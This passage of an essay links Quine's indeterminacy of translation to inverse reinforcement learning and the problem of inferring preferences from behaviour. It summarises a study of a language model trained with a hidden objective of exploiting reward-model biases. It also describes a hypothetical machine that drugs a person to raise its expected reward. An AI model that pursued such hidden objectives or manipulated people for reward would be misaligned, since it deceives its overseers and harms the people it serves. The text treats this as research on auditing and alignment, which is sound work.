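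| Reversed short-sighted | −0.3 now, 0.5 later | Takes the action that looks worst, counting later rewards at 40 per cent | Serve the slice |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the perfect, indifferent and reversed perfect pairs degenerate. Anyone can construct them for any policy without knowing anything else about the person. The perfect pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to every other action. A planner that always chooses the action with the largest immediate reward then reproduces the person's policy, and no planner could do better, since this policy earns the maximum at every step. Reversing a pair means changing the sign of every reward and using a planner that produces, for each reward function, the policy the original planner would produce for its negative. The two changes cancel, so the reversed pair gives the same policy.

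Economists who infer a person's preferences from his choices, a method called revealed preference, come close to adopting the perfect pair. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this as an approximation but think people can take it too far, since someone can miss a goal within reach without wanting to.

### How much a wrong guess can cost

The table's last column matters to anyone who wants a machine to help Martin. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage by regret, the gap between the highest total reward any policy could earn under the true reward function and the total the machine's policy earns. They call regret "high" when this gap is close to the largest possible.

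Suppose the right treatment of the cake earns 1 and the wrong one earns −1, and the machine doesn't know which is which. Whether it serves the slice or clears the cake away, its regret may be 2. Tossing a coin limits the risk, giving an average regret of 1 under either reward, half of the worst case. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that no policy can guarantee less than half of the worst-case regret, and a reward function R and its reversal −R show why. Under R, the machine's regret is the best possible total minus what it gets. Under −R, its regret is what it gets minus the worst possible total. The two regrets add up to the difference between the best and worst totals, so at least one of them is half that difference or more.

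This ambiguity is different from those that Amin and Singh described. They could find out whether an agent cared about a second square by rearranging the walls of its maze. But if nobody knows how well the agent plans, its behaviour in the new maze has as many explanations as in the old one.

### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Results of this kind usually become less troubling once simpler hypotheses get more weight. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. They argue that, by this measure, the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.

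1. Take the shortest program that describes any pair compatible with Martin.
2. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The program now describes his policy.
3. Add an instruction that gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and attach the planner that grabs the largest reward. The program now describes the perfect pair.

So the perfect pair needs only a few more instructions than the simplest pair. If the shortest program were a million bits long, the extra instructions might add a few hundred. A similar construction works for the indifferent and reversed perfect pairs. Reversing any pair takes only two minus signs, so simplicity hardly distinguishes Martin's real wishes from their exact opposites.

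The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express these few operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that unreasonable languages exist. For example, someone could design one in which the symbol 0 stands for the short-sighted pair and every other pair takes pages to write out. They also admit that there is no settled account of what makes a language reasonable.

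Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other ways of measuring simplicity. A program for the perfect pair might run slowly, because it has to consult the policy once for every available action, but a planner that can read the reward function's source code can skip this. Requiring a simple reward function still allows the indifferent pair, which has the simplest one possible, and requiring a simple planner still allows the perfect pair. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but someone could get around this by using the indifferent pair for half of Martin's life and the perfect pair for the rest. Rohin Shah, in a note introducing Armstrong's short account of the result, points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He finds it suggestive, but it doesn't clearly extend to the techniques machine-learning engineers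 use to keep their models simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is more complicated than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would not select it. People will pay more for something after thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to include the size of every such bias in every situation. It also has to specify which choices are rational, even where people disagree. In 1974 experiments on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people differed over which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The degenerate pairs need none of this information, since Martin never makes a mistake under the perfect pair and always makes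 the worst possible mistake under its reversal.

This argument has a gap. The sensible pair may be very complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program that produces the behaviour might turn out to be the sensible pair itself. The program for the perfect pair would then contain the sensible pair plus a few extra instructions, and always choosing the shortest program would give the right pair. The best answer available to Armstrong and Mindermann is that the sensible pair determines how big a mistake each action is, as well as which actions Martin takes. A program that yields both must be longer than one that yields only the actions, unless some short recipe derives the mistakes from the actions, and centuries of work on rationality have not produced one. That makes their claim likely, but they offer it only as a conjecture.

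A second objection is that the reversed pair needs extra minus signs, which make its program longer. Under the usual way of turning program length into probability, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so ten extra bits would make the reversed pair about a thousand times less probable than the original. No later observation would change those odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour. But which pair needs the extra signs depends on the programming language. One language might have a built-in command for finding the largest number and another a command for finding the smallest, and neither command is more natural than the other. A preference for shorter programs can therefore favour Martin's real wishes over their opposites only if the person who chose the language had already favoured them.

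### Does Jackman's reply remove the reversed pair?

A reversed pair works like Massey's dual manual, in which two changes also cancel each other out. Jackman replied to Massey that trying to win is part of what winning means.

The same reply works against the reversed perfect pair. According to that pair, Martin always brings about the outcome he ranks lowest. Anyone that reliable is pursuing the outcome he brings about, and it is hard to see what "wanting" could mean if he doesn't want it. Engineers often describe a thermostat as minimising a cost where a computer scientist would say it maximises a reward, and nobody thinks they disagree about the thermostat.

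The reply shows that there is no rival account of Martin here, but it doesn't make the reversed reward function safe to use. The function's numbers are costs, because Martin minimises them. If someone copies them down, forgets that they came with a planner that minimises, and tells a machine to maximise them, the machine will work against Martin.

Jackman's reply also does not rule out rival interpretations on which Martin is trying to win. Both the short-sighted pair and the perfect pair have him going after good things. They differ on whether the second slice was a success or a lapse. Jackman himself must allow for lapses, because he thinks people can lose on purpose as long as they generally play to win. He mentions athletics meetings where the second-place runner would reportedly have to take a drug test. Some runners visibly tried to avoid second place while still appearing to race for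 it. A list of finishing times would fit both a runner who was trying to avoid second place and one who wanted it but wasn't fast enough.

Reversal is therefore a real possibility in a small part of someone's life. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, which is improbable, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win big, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. For this hand, her two possible reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and she plays rationally under either, because each goes with a different belief about Bob's cards. In practice we would look at what she does on other occasions, such as when she knows what Bob is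 holding. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but they add that drawing conclusions about Alice from those occasions already requires assuming a great deal about how people think.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumption" for a belief about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that cannot be derived from observation alone. People make these assumptions constantly. We think someone who pays more for chocolate because it tastes better is acting sensibly, and someone who pays more because of her social security number is making a mistake, though in both cases we see only a person paying more. People often agree when they judge each other's character. Since the no-free-lunch result applies to people as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some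 normative assumptions. They compare the problem to David Hume's point that facts about what is the case do not entail anything about what ought to be.

The comparison raises a question about the paper's abstract, which mentions "the true decomposition" of a person's behaviour into planner and reward and so suggests a hidden fact. The body of the paper instead calls a pair "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, and notes that a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably solve the problem by itself. If a pair is right because people would judge it right, and their judgements vary with culture and even with the order of the questions, there may be no single right pair.

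Armstrong has stated the more radical view: "Humans have no values… nor do any agent", unless one makes strong assumptions about their rationality. He illustrates it with a simple machine that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. Perhaps the machine wants the first button pressed and the switch interferes with it, as forcible brain surgery might interfere with a person. Perhaps it wants the second button pressed and the switch frees it, as a person might be freed from tiresome social obligations. Or perhaps the switch changes which button it enjoys. Since the description of the machine is complete, no further discovery about this machine could make one of these accounts true.

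Armstrong still describes a way for machines to learn what people want. In *Learning "known" information when the information is not actually known*, he describes people as having partial models of the world, each with clear preferences inside it, and argues that someone has to construct a complete reward function from these. He imagines a machine asking a man what he really wants. The man says money, and confirms it when asked whether he is sure. A machine designed on the assumption that people already know their true reward function would then devote itself to making money. A machine designed on Armstrong's view would keep asking questions, such as whether the man would still want a fortune if he couldn't spend it and everyone despised him.

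His 2019 research agenda was a plan for this construction. According to the Future of Life Institute (2019), it leaves most of the inference of preferences to the machine, but people have to build in the right assumptions and definitions. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he applied the procedure to a simple agent with "contradictory and underdefined" preferences and combined them into one utility function. By 2022, when he was interviewed on episode 18 of the podcast AXRP, he was working on the related question of how a machine should extend a concept to circumstances unlike those in which it learned the concept. For example, it might have to decide whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

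Under these proposals, getting someone's preferences right means constructing them well rather than recovering a fact that was there all along. That seems a reasonable aim, but it moves the difficulty to the rules for combining preferences, which observing the person won't supply either.

### Learning biases from data

Other researchers have tried to infer a person's biases and preferences together, and they succeed to the extent that they limit the planners they consider. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, inferred preferences along with two specific biases: planning only a short way ahead and giving too little weight to later rewards.

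Martin's cake is an example. In the morning, the taste and the illness are both in the future, so he counts both at 40 per cent. A second slice that evening looks worth 0.4 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.08, and he asks his wife not to bring home any more cake. At the table he eats it anyway. If the observer assumes that cake is worth the same to him in the morning and in the evening, and that he always does what looks best, the observer can infer from these two choices that he neglects the future, and could infer by how much from enough choices of this kind. The perfect pair still fits his behaviour, with a reward of 1 for making the request in the morning and 1 for eating the cake in the evening. The observer has excluded it by assuming that his tastes don't change during the day, which is a mild normative assumption.

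Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in a more ambitious attempt, in which a learning program used a very flexible planner that started out almost rational and then adapted to fit an agent with systematic biases. Because the planner starts near rationality, the program is unlikely to end up with a reversed one. They hope that a few such minimal assumptions, with enough data, will let a program infer the rest. Assumptions that are too strong carry a different danger, because a wrong model of how people choose can lead a machine to make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

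Learning from people's judgements still requires a model of how they make them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result as one reason to prefer interactive feedback, in which people respond to what a machine does, over demonstrations. But Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that learning a reward function from human feedback always assumes some model of human preferences, stated or not, and that a poor model risks a poor approximation of what people want. They tested whether they could influence people to express preferences that fit the model more closely. If this works, the machine will learn more accurately from people's judgements, though one may wonder how far those judgements are still their own.

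### Watching someone who is still learning

A person may also choose badly because she hasn't yet found out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who tries to infer such a person's reward function while she is still learning it. The paper's example is a service that recommends films to someone who tries several genres before discovering that she mostly enjoys thrillers. The observer sees her choices but not the rewards she experiences.

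They compare two models of the learner. One is a no-regret learner, whose average shortfall, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can predict her favourite by guessing that whatever she chose last is the best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this observer's total loss is at most one point more than the learner's.

An observer can count on learning only a no-regret learner's preferred action in each state. Suppose the learner picks a thriller every time. She may like thrillers and get nothing from other films, or she may enjoy all films equally. Whichever account the observer chooses, the other may be true, and more observation never shrinks the error in the estimated rewards.

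The other model is a Boltzmann learner, who chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best, and whose estimates of the rewards get more accurate with time. Her occasional comedies help the observer work out how much more she values one kind of film than another. Suppose she ends up choosing thrillers 70 per cent of the time, comedies 20 per cent and musicals 10 per cent. The observer can find the difference in reward between any two by taking the natural logarithm of the ratio of their percentages and dividing it by β, which measures how reliably she picks what she thinks is better. If β is 1, a thriller is worth about 1.25 more to her than a comedy, and a comedy about 0.69 more than a musical. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of such estimates shrinks to zero if she learns fast enough. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the observer can also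 predict how often she will choose each film, and they acknowledge that real people's limitations don't follow the Boltzmann formula.

Watching someone's choices change over time can tell the reversed pair apart only with a further assumption, that people usually get better at getting what they want. Under that assumption, a steady drift towards thrillers would suggest that she prefers them. On the reversed account, thrillers bore her and she is getting steadily better at choosing what bores her. The definitions of both learners exclude that, because each says that the learner approaches good choices under her true reward function. The assumption is easy to accept, for the reason Jackman gives, but it doesn't come from the data.

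### Acting on half of a pair

The argument against simplicity seems to prove too much, since someone could construct degenerate theories in physics too. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could ever favour one theory over the other, but he argues that this doesn't matter in practice because both work equally well for making predictions. By contrast, two accounts of a person's preferences may predict the same behaviour for ever and still lead to vastly different results if a machine tries to satisfy them.

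The difference lies in how people use the account. A translator uses her whole manual. With Massey's dual manual, she reverses both the sentences and the speech acts, so the reversals cancel and she communicates with the speakers as well as anyone. Someone who wants a machine to imitate Martin can likewise use any of the five pairs, because each yields the same behaviour when its planner and reward function are kept together. But a machine meant to help Martin keeps the reward function attributed to him and replaces his planner with its own, better one, so any error in the reward function that the planner was cancelling goes uncorrected.

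So the choice of pair matters even though it doesn't change predictions about Martin on his own. One reader of Armstrong's post gave an example in which neither account treats people as perfectly rational. A machine might infer that a man who can't wake up without coffee would rather not drink it, and help him cut down. It might also notice that people who try heroin go on to want it, infer that everybody wants heroin and that not having tried it is a mistake, and help them try it. Each inference splits behaviour into a wish and an error, and both fit what people do.

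A machine that can change people has a further incentive to do harm. A person's policy covers what he would do in every situation, including after being drugged. Suppose the machine could give Martin a drug that makes him crave tapping his foot. Without the drug, he would get 10 points over his lifetime from the things he wants now. With it, he would get 9.5 points from those things and also tap his foot all day, which would bring his total to 100 if the craving counted as a wish of his own. The machine puts a 99 per cent probability on the craving not counting. Its expected total is 10 if it leaves him alone and 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, if it drugs him, so it drugs him. Armstrong and Mindermann give the general form of this calculation and note that the incentive doesn't depend on such odd cravings. If Martin plans badly, a machine that has his reward function exactly right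 can still get a higher total by taking over his decisions.

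## Evidence from inside: the brain, the network and the person's own word

The five accounts of Martin and his second slice of cake agree about everything he will ever do. If only one of them is true, something besides his outward behaviour must make it true. The obvious candidates are his brain and his own knowledge of what he wants. Quine denied that either could settle what people mean. His reasons are good for language but apply only partly to wants.

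### Why Quine kept out of the speaker's head

Quine compared people who share a language to bushes trimmed to the same outward shape, whose twigs grow differently inside. Later, in *Pursuit of Truth*, he called speakers dissimilar machines with similar programs. Other people can check a learner's speech only at certain public points, such as when she and they can all see the rabbit. On his view, what happens in her mind between those points has no bearing on how well she knows the language.

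This shows that brains can vary without affecting language, but not that a brain scan would be useless to a translator. Quine has a better argument for that, which answers the common view that someone who speaks both languages perfectly must know which translations are right, perhaps because a single state of her brain goes with both "Gavagai" and its true English equivalent. Quine is willing to suppose that there is such a state, but he says it would only be her own private translation manual, stored somehow in her nerves. Another bilingual might have a different manual and still match her in everything either would say in English or in the foreign language. They would differ only when they translated. So a scanner could reveal which manual each of them uses, but not which manual is correct.

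The bilingual gains little by examining her own mind, either. When she writes a translation manual, her English self is in the linguist's position and her foreign self is the informant. She can run the tests in her imagination and translate many more remarks outright than the linguist can. She still has to guess how to pair the remaining words, though the guesses will seem obvious to her.

A hidden relation between words and things would also be a problem for Quine. As George points out, he could then hardly hold together that his own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits, that someone could correctly say Smith's refers to cabbages, and that he and Smith don't differ in any relevant physical or behavioural way. Quine avoids the conflict by holding that a claim about another person's reference only pairs words with words.

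The bilingual argument depends on two bilinguals who differ. Suppose instead that scans showed that everyone's brain follows a moving animal as one object and ignores its arbitrary parts. Quine would not have been surprised, since he thought that people have an innate tendency to pick out whole bodies, and he called it gratuitous to swap them for proxies. Someone who thinks a manual describes how speakers produce their sentences would count the scans as strong evidence for rabbits over rabbit parts. Quine would say they explain why linguists find the rabbit manual so natural, but he would not use them to narrow the choice of manuals.

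### What speakers know about their own words

Searle's *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987) starts from the assumption he finds in Quine, that nothing mental connects a stimulus to the words that follow it. He argues that if this were true, there would be no difference, even for the speaker, between meaning rabbit and meaning rabbit stage. Since every speaker knows there is a difference, Searle takes the argument for indeterminacy to refute the behaviourism it starts from. He adds that nobody could follow Quine's argument without already understanding that "rabbit" and "rabbit part" differ in meaning.

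A lecture handout, *Objections to Quine and Davidson* (2020), has a good answer to the last point. The two expressions do differ in meaning in English, and English speakers use them differently, but Quine asked whether either of them captures "gavagai". The handout also casts doubt on Searle's example of two Frenchmen, Henri and Pierre. John says in English that there is a rabbit there. Henri translates this into French as a remark about a rabbit stage, and Pierre as a remark about a rabbit part. Searle says that both are wrong because their English is poor. They are wrong, but they have departed from an established manual for translating between English and French, so the example can't show what would make a manual right where none is established.

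Searle also objects to Quine's comparison of meaning with motion. Once we choose a frame of reference, no question remains about how fast a truck is going, but Searle thinks that after we choose a translation manual we can still ask what John really meant. The handout replies that people once felt just as sure about absolute motion. If someone is walking at 5 miles an hour relative to one thing and is at rest relative to another, it would be odd for him to insist that he simply knows his real speed is 25.

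According to Hossein Khani's *Quine and First-Person Authority*, Quine never explicitly addressed the contrast between knowing one's own meaning and working out somebody else's, so his answer has to be inferred from what he wrote on other subjects. He held that a person could translate even English perversely into English, by going into the foreign language with one manual and coming back with the other. "There's a rabbit" becomes "Gavagai" on the rabbit manual, and "Gavagai" becomes "There's an undetached rabbit part" on the part manual. If a speaker protests "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits, and not their parts!", that sentence must be translated too, just as the linguist had to translate the informant's answers about sameness. In practice nobody translates their own language this way, because people take its words at face value.

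Hossein Khani thinks Searle repeats the mistake that Quine found in Chomsky. If meanings were fixed for each speaker in his own language, they would be fixed for the man who says "gavagai", and the linguist would merely not know them. Hossein Khani is right that Quine must deny this, but Searle would happily accept it. For the same reason, Hossein Khani thinks Peter Hylton concedes too much when he defends Quine by saying that the question of indeterminacy doesn't arise while we are just using our language.

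His own proposal comes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. We rely on observation to say what other people mean or believe, but not to say what we ourselves mean or believe. Learning a word such as "means" or "believes" involves learning to use it in both ways. A speaker's authority about herself is then part of mastering the language and doesn't require her to have inspected any inner meaning. Donald Davidson objected that it would be strange to trust claims made without evidence more than claims made with it. Strawson's account explains why we let people speak for themselves, but not why they are so often right.

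### Asking people what they want

Suppose Martin says "I'll regret this" while eating the cake. His remark supports the account on which he neglects the future over the account on which he never makes a mistake only if we assume that people usually try to report their wishes truthfully and usually succeed. Without that assumption, a defender of the second account can treat the remark as part of his policy, like everything else he does, and give him a reward of 1 for eating the cake and another for saying that he will regret it. Almost everyone makes the assumption, but it is of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann called normative.

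Self-reports are more informative in the case of the woman and the shop. Under one reward function she enjoys each moment there, and under the other she gets a single thrill on arrival. No journey she could make would show which is right. She can presumably tell whether she enjoyed the last hour, and Quine's example of "ouch" suggests how her report could be informative. A child learns the word from knocks and winces, then uses it correctly for stomach pains that nobody else could detect. "I'm enjoying this" could work in the same way, since people learn it alongside smiles and still use it when they keep a straight face.

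Quine demanded behaviourism only of linguists, so his reasons for ignoring what happens inside a speaker do not apply to inferring rewards from behaviour. A community's corrections don't determine whether a woman enjoys being in a shop, so her brain and her feelings are admissible evidence even by his standards.

People are less reliable about why they chose something than about whether something hurts. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph instead. The participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't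 notice, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. Rival accounts of what a person wants usually attribute different reasons to her, so this is where her self-knowledge most needs to be reliable.

### Value in the brain

If Martin's brain contained a signal for how much he wants each thing, a scientist could read it without relying on his testimony. The best-known evidence for such a signal comes from monkeys. In *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value* (2006), Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded single neurons just above the eyes while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. They used the choices to put both juices on a single scale. If a monkey took one drop of juice A as readily as four drops of juice B, for example, it valued a drop of A four times as much as a drop of B. Some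 neurons fired in proportion to the value of one of the offers, others in proportion to the value of the chosen juice, and others according to which juice the monkey chose. The firing didn't depend on where the offers appeared or which way the monkey had to look.

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)*, Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021) doubt that brains normally compute value in this sense, as a number on one scale that covers all options and is used to choose between them. They argue that the economic concept of value itself limits what anyone can learn about its basis in the brain. In the juice experiment, the researchers took the four-to-one ratio from the monkey's choices and then looked for neurons that matched it. But a better offer also attracts more attention and makes the animal more eager, so a neuron could match the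 ratio without recording value. Hayden and Niv propose instead that animals learn directly what to do in each situation. An animal that had learned only which offer to take would still choose as if A were worth four of B.

The best reply uses causal evidence as well as correlation. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, Ballesta and colleagues (2020) passed currents through the same region while monkeys chose. Weak currents raised the value of individual offers, as judged by the choices, and shifted those choices in a predictable direction. Strong currents made the choices more erratic. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the neurons merely reflect attention to a decision made elsewhere. They don't quite refute Hayden and Niv, because a current could also strengthen a learned tendency to take a particular offer, but it is no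 longer plausible that the region has no part in choosing.

Even a perfect value signal would not rule out every rival account. The even and gloomy accounts of the woman with the umbrella both put the values of taking it and leaving it in the ratio 6 to 5. A neuron's firing rate has no fixed conversion into units of value, so a signal for the overall value of each act would fit both accounts. To tell them apart, a scientist would need separate signals for how likely she thinks rain is and how bad she finds getting wet.

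For the two rewards in the shop, the answer depends on which signal the brain carries. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that a monkey's dopamine neurons fire when juice arrives unexpectedly, hardly respond to juice that a signal has predicted, and pause when the predicted juice fails to come. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, explained this as a prediction error:

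error = reward + γ × (value of the new state) − (value of the old state)

The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward. Under R, which rewards the woman for being in the shop, home and the shop both have a value of 10. Under R′, which rewards her for arriving there, home has a value of 10 and the shop has a value of 0.

| What happens | Error under R | Error under R′ |
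|---|---|---|
| She reaches the shop as expected | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| She slips on the way and is still at home | 0 + 9 − 10 = −1 | 0 + 9 − 10 = −1 |
| A fire alarm sends her home from the shop | 0 + 9 − 10 = −1 | −10 + 9 − 0 = −1 |

The errors are always the same under R and R′, because whatever shaping adds to the reward it takes away from the difference in values. A scientist who recorded only the dopamine neurons could therefore never tell R from R′. Neurons that encoded the value of each state would separate them, since they would fire equally at home and in the shop under R and very differently under R′. Someone could still defend R′ by claiming that these neurons encode value plus a correction that is 10 in the shop, but similar corrections made the rabbit-part manual clumsy.

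### When the training reward is on record

Artificial agents are easier to inspect than people, because their programmers chose the reward and anyone with the files can read every number in the network. But the reward function was only used to train the network. During training, one program computes the reward and another adjusts the network's weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Engineers can delete both programs when training ends, and the network will act as before. Any goal that would have earned the same rewards during training could be the one the network now pursues, which is how agents trained to collect a coin came to run to the end of the level.

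The same holds for a machine trained to do the woman's shopping. The file shows whether its programmer rewarded it for being in the shop or for arriving. If it learned with a critic, as the CoinRun agents did, the critic's estimate for the shop will be near 10 in one case and near 0 in the other. So the difference between R and R′, which her walks could not reveal, is recorded in the machine. But the actor chooses moves without using the critic, so once the engineers delete the critic, two perfectly trained machines, one trained on R and the other on R′, may have no differences related to the shop.

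Language models add a complication because part of their training reward is itself learned. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's replies, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and the language model learns to produce replies that the second network scores highly. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes the opacity of this learned reward as a key limitation and IRL as one way to probe it. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applies IRL in this way, treating an RLHF-trained model's replies as expert demonstrations and looking for the reward function behind the model's training with a maximum-margin method like the one Ng and Russell used. One motive is to catch models that exploit accidental features of the reward without serving the people who gave the feedback. In *Imitating Language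 via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) instead use IRL to fine-tune language models, extracting a reward from examples and training on whole sequences.

IRL of this kind looks only at what a model writes, so it inherits every ambiguity of the method. Treating the replies as an expert's is also a strong assumption. A language model has acquired most of its habits from predicting text before RLHF begins, and RLHF usually penalises it for moving far from them. If training fully succeeds, the result has a simple form:

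new chance of a reply ∝ old chance × e^(reward/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model answers a certain complaint politely 80 per cent of the time and curtly 20 per cent. An observer who sees only this, and treats the model as choosing better replies more often, will credit politeness with an advantage of β × ln 4, or about 1.39β. If the model was polite only 20 per cent of the time before RLHF, the odds have risen sixteenfold and the true advantage is β × ln 16, about 2.77β. If it was polite 80 per cent of the time all along, there was no reward for politeness at all.

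For a machine, the observer can check which of these happened because the engineers usually keep a copy of the earlier model, whereas there is no copy of Martin from before he learned to like cake. She can also compare the reward she infers with the recorded reward. A mismatch means that training stopped short or that the model generalised in its own way.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could discover an objective that had been deliberately trained into a language model. They first used invented documents to teach the model that the networks which score replies have 52 odd biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also exploited others, for which it had never been rewarded, which suggests that it had a general goal of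 doing whatever the networks score highly rather than a set of separate habits. Four teams who had not been told about the training then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data identified the hidden objective, using methods that included examining its internal activity. The team that could only converse with the model did not.

Access to the inside clearly helped the teams find out much faster where to look, as a map of the streets would help the observer who wants to know why the woman walks through the park. But the two rivals in this experiment already differed in behaviour, so anyone who had thought to ask about the right biases could have told them apart from outside.

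### Several readings of one network

Reading a network's weights may not settle what the network computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards for explaining a network's mechanism pick out a single explanation, using networks small enough to list every candidate. Often several circuits within a network could reproduce its behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started with candidate algorithms and searched for them in the network, several algorithms fitted, and one algorithm fitted in several places.

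A toy circuit shows how this can happen. It has two inputs, A and B, and its output should be on when exactly one input is on. Unit u is on when at least one input is on, unit v is on when both are, and the output is on when u is on and v is off. The natural reading takes "on" to mean "true", so u computes "A or B" and v computes "A and B". But an engineer may equally take "off" to mean "true" throughout the circuit. Unit u is off only when both inputs are off, so it now computes "A and B". Unit v is off when at least one input is off, so it now computes "A or B". The output is now true exactly when the inputs are the same. This is Massey's exchange of "and" with "or" applied to a circuit, and no measurement will show which reading is correct.

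Here too the two readings are hardly rivals, because they make the same predictions about every unit. But a researcher who takes the label "and" from the second reading and forgets that "off" meant "true" in it will misdescribe what u responds to. The multiple circuits are different, because researchers can switch off each one in turn and see whether the network still works. If it works with either one switched off, it contains two circuits, and there is no further question about which is the real one.

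A method for finding out what a language model believes has the same problem of reversal. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked inside models for a signal that gives every statement a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers for a statement and its denial adding up to 1, as probabilities of truth would. Such a signal might give 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.1 to its denial. Subtracting every number from 1 produces a signal that meets the condition just as well but measures falsehood. The researcher can tell which signal measures truth by checking a few sentences already known to be true or false.

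They won't always settle what the signal is about. Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that signals with nothing to do with truth can also satisfy the condition. When a text mentioned the opinion of a character called Alice, the method could pick up her opinion instead of the facts. As with the coin, researchers can tell the two apart, in this case by using texts in which Alice is wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that two methods for measuring a model's beliefs, including this one, failed to generalise in very basic ways, for example to negated sentences. A supposed belief signal that doesn't reverse when a sentence is negated fails the test Quine's linguist uses to find the word for "not".

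David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should aim to describe AI systems in terms of beliefs, desires and similar attitudes. He challenges them to build a "thought log", a running record of all a system's relevant attitudes. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025) approaches chatbots through interpretationism, the view that to have a desire is to be best interpreted as having it. On this view, examining the network's internals can help to predict a chatbot's behaviour, but it can't reveal that the best interpretation of that behaviour was false.

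The entries in a thought log would be sentences in the researcher's language. Suppose one of them reads "wants the user to be pleased", and somebody proposes "wants a high rating" instead. The researcher can invent a user who is pleased but gives low ratings, then observe the network's internal signals and the model's behaviour. This will often decide between the two entries. But the network may have only one signal for both, because it has never encountered a pleased user who gave a low rating or a displeased user who gave a high one, and its response to the invented user may be erratic. In that case it has no more detailed goal for the log to record, and the researcher's choice between the two phrases reflects a distinction in English more than one in the network.
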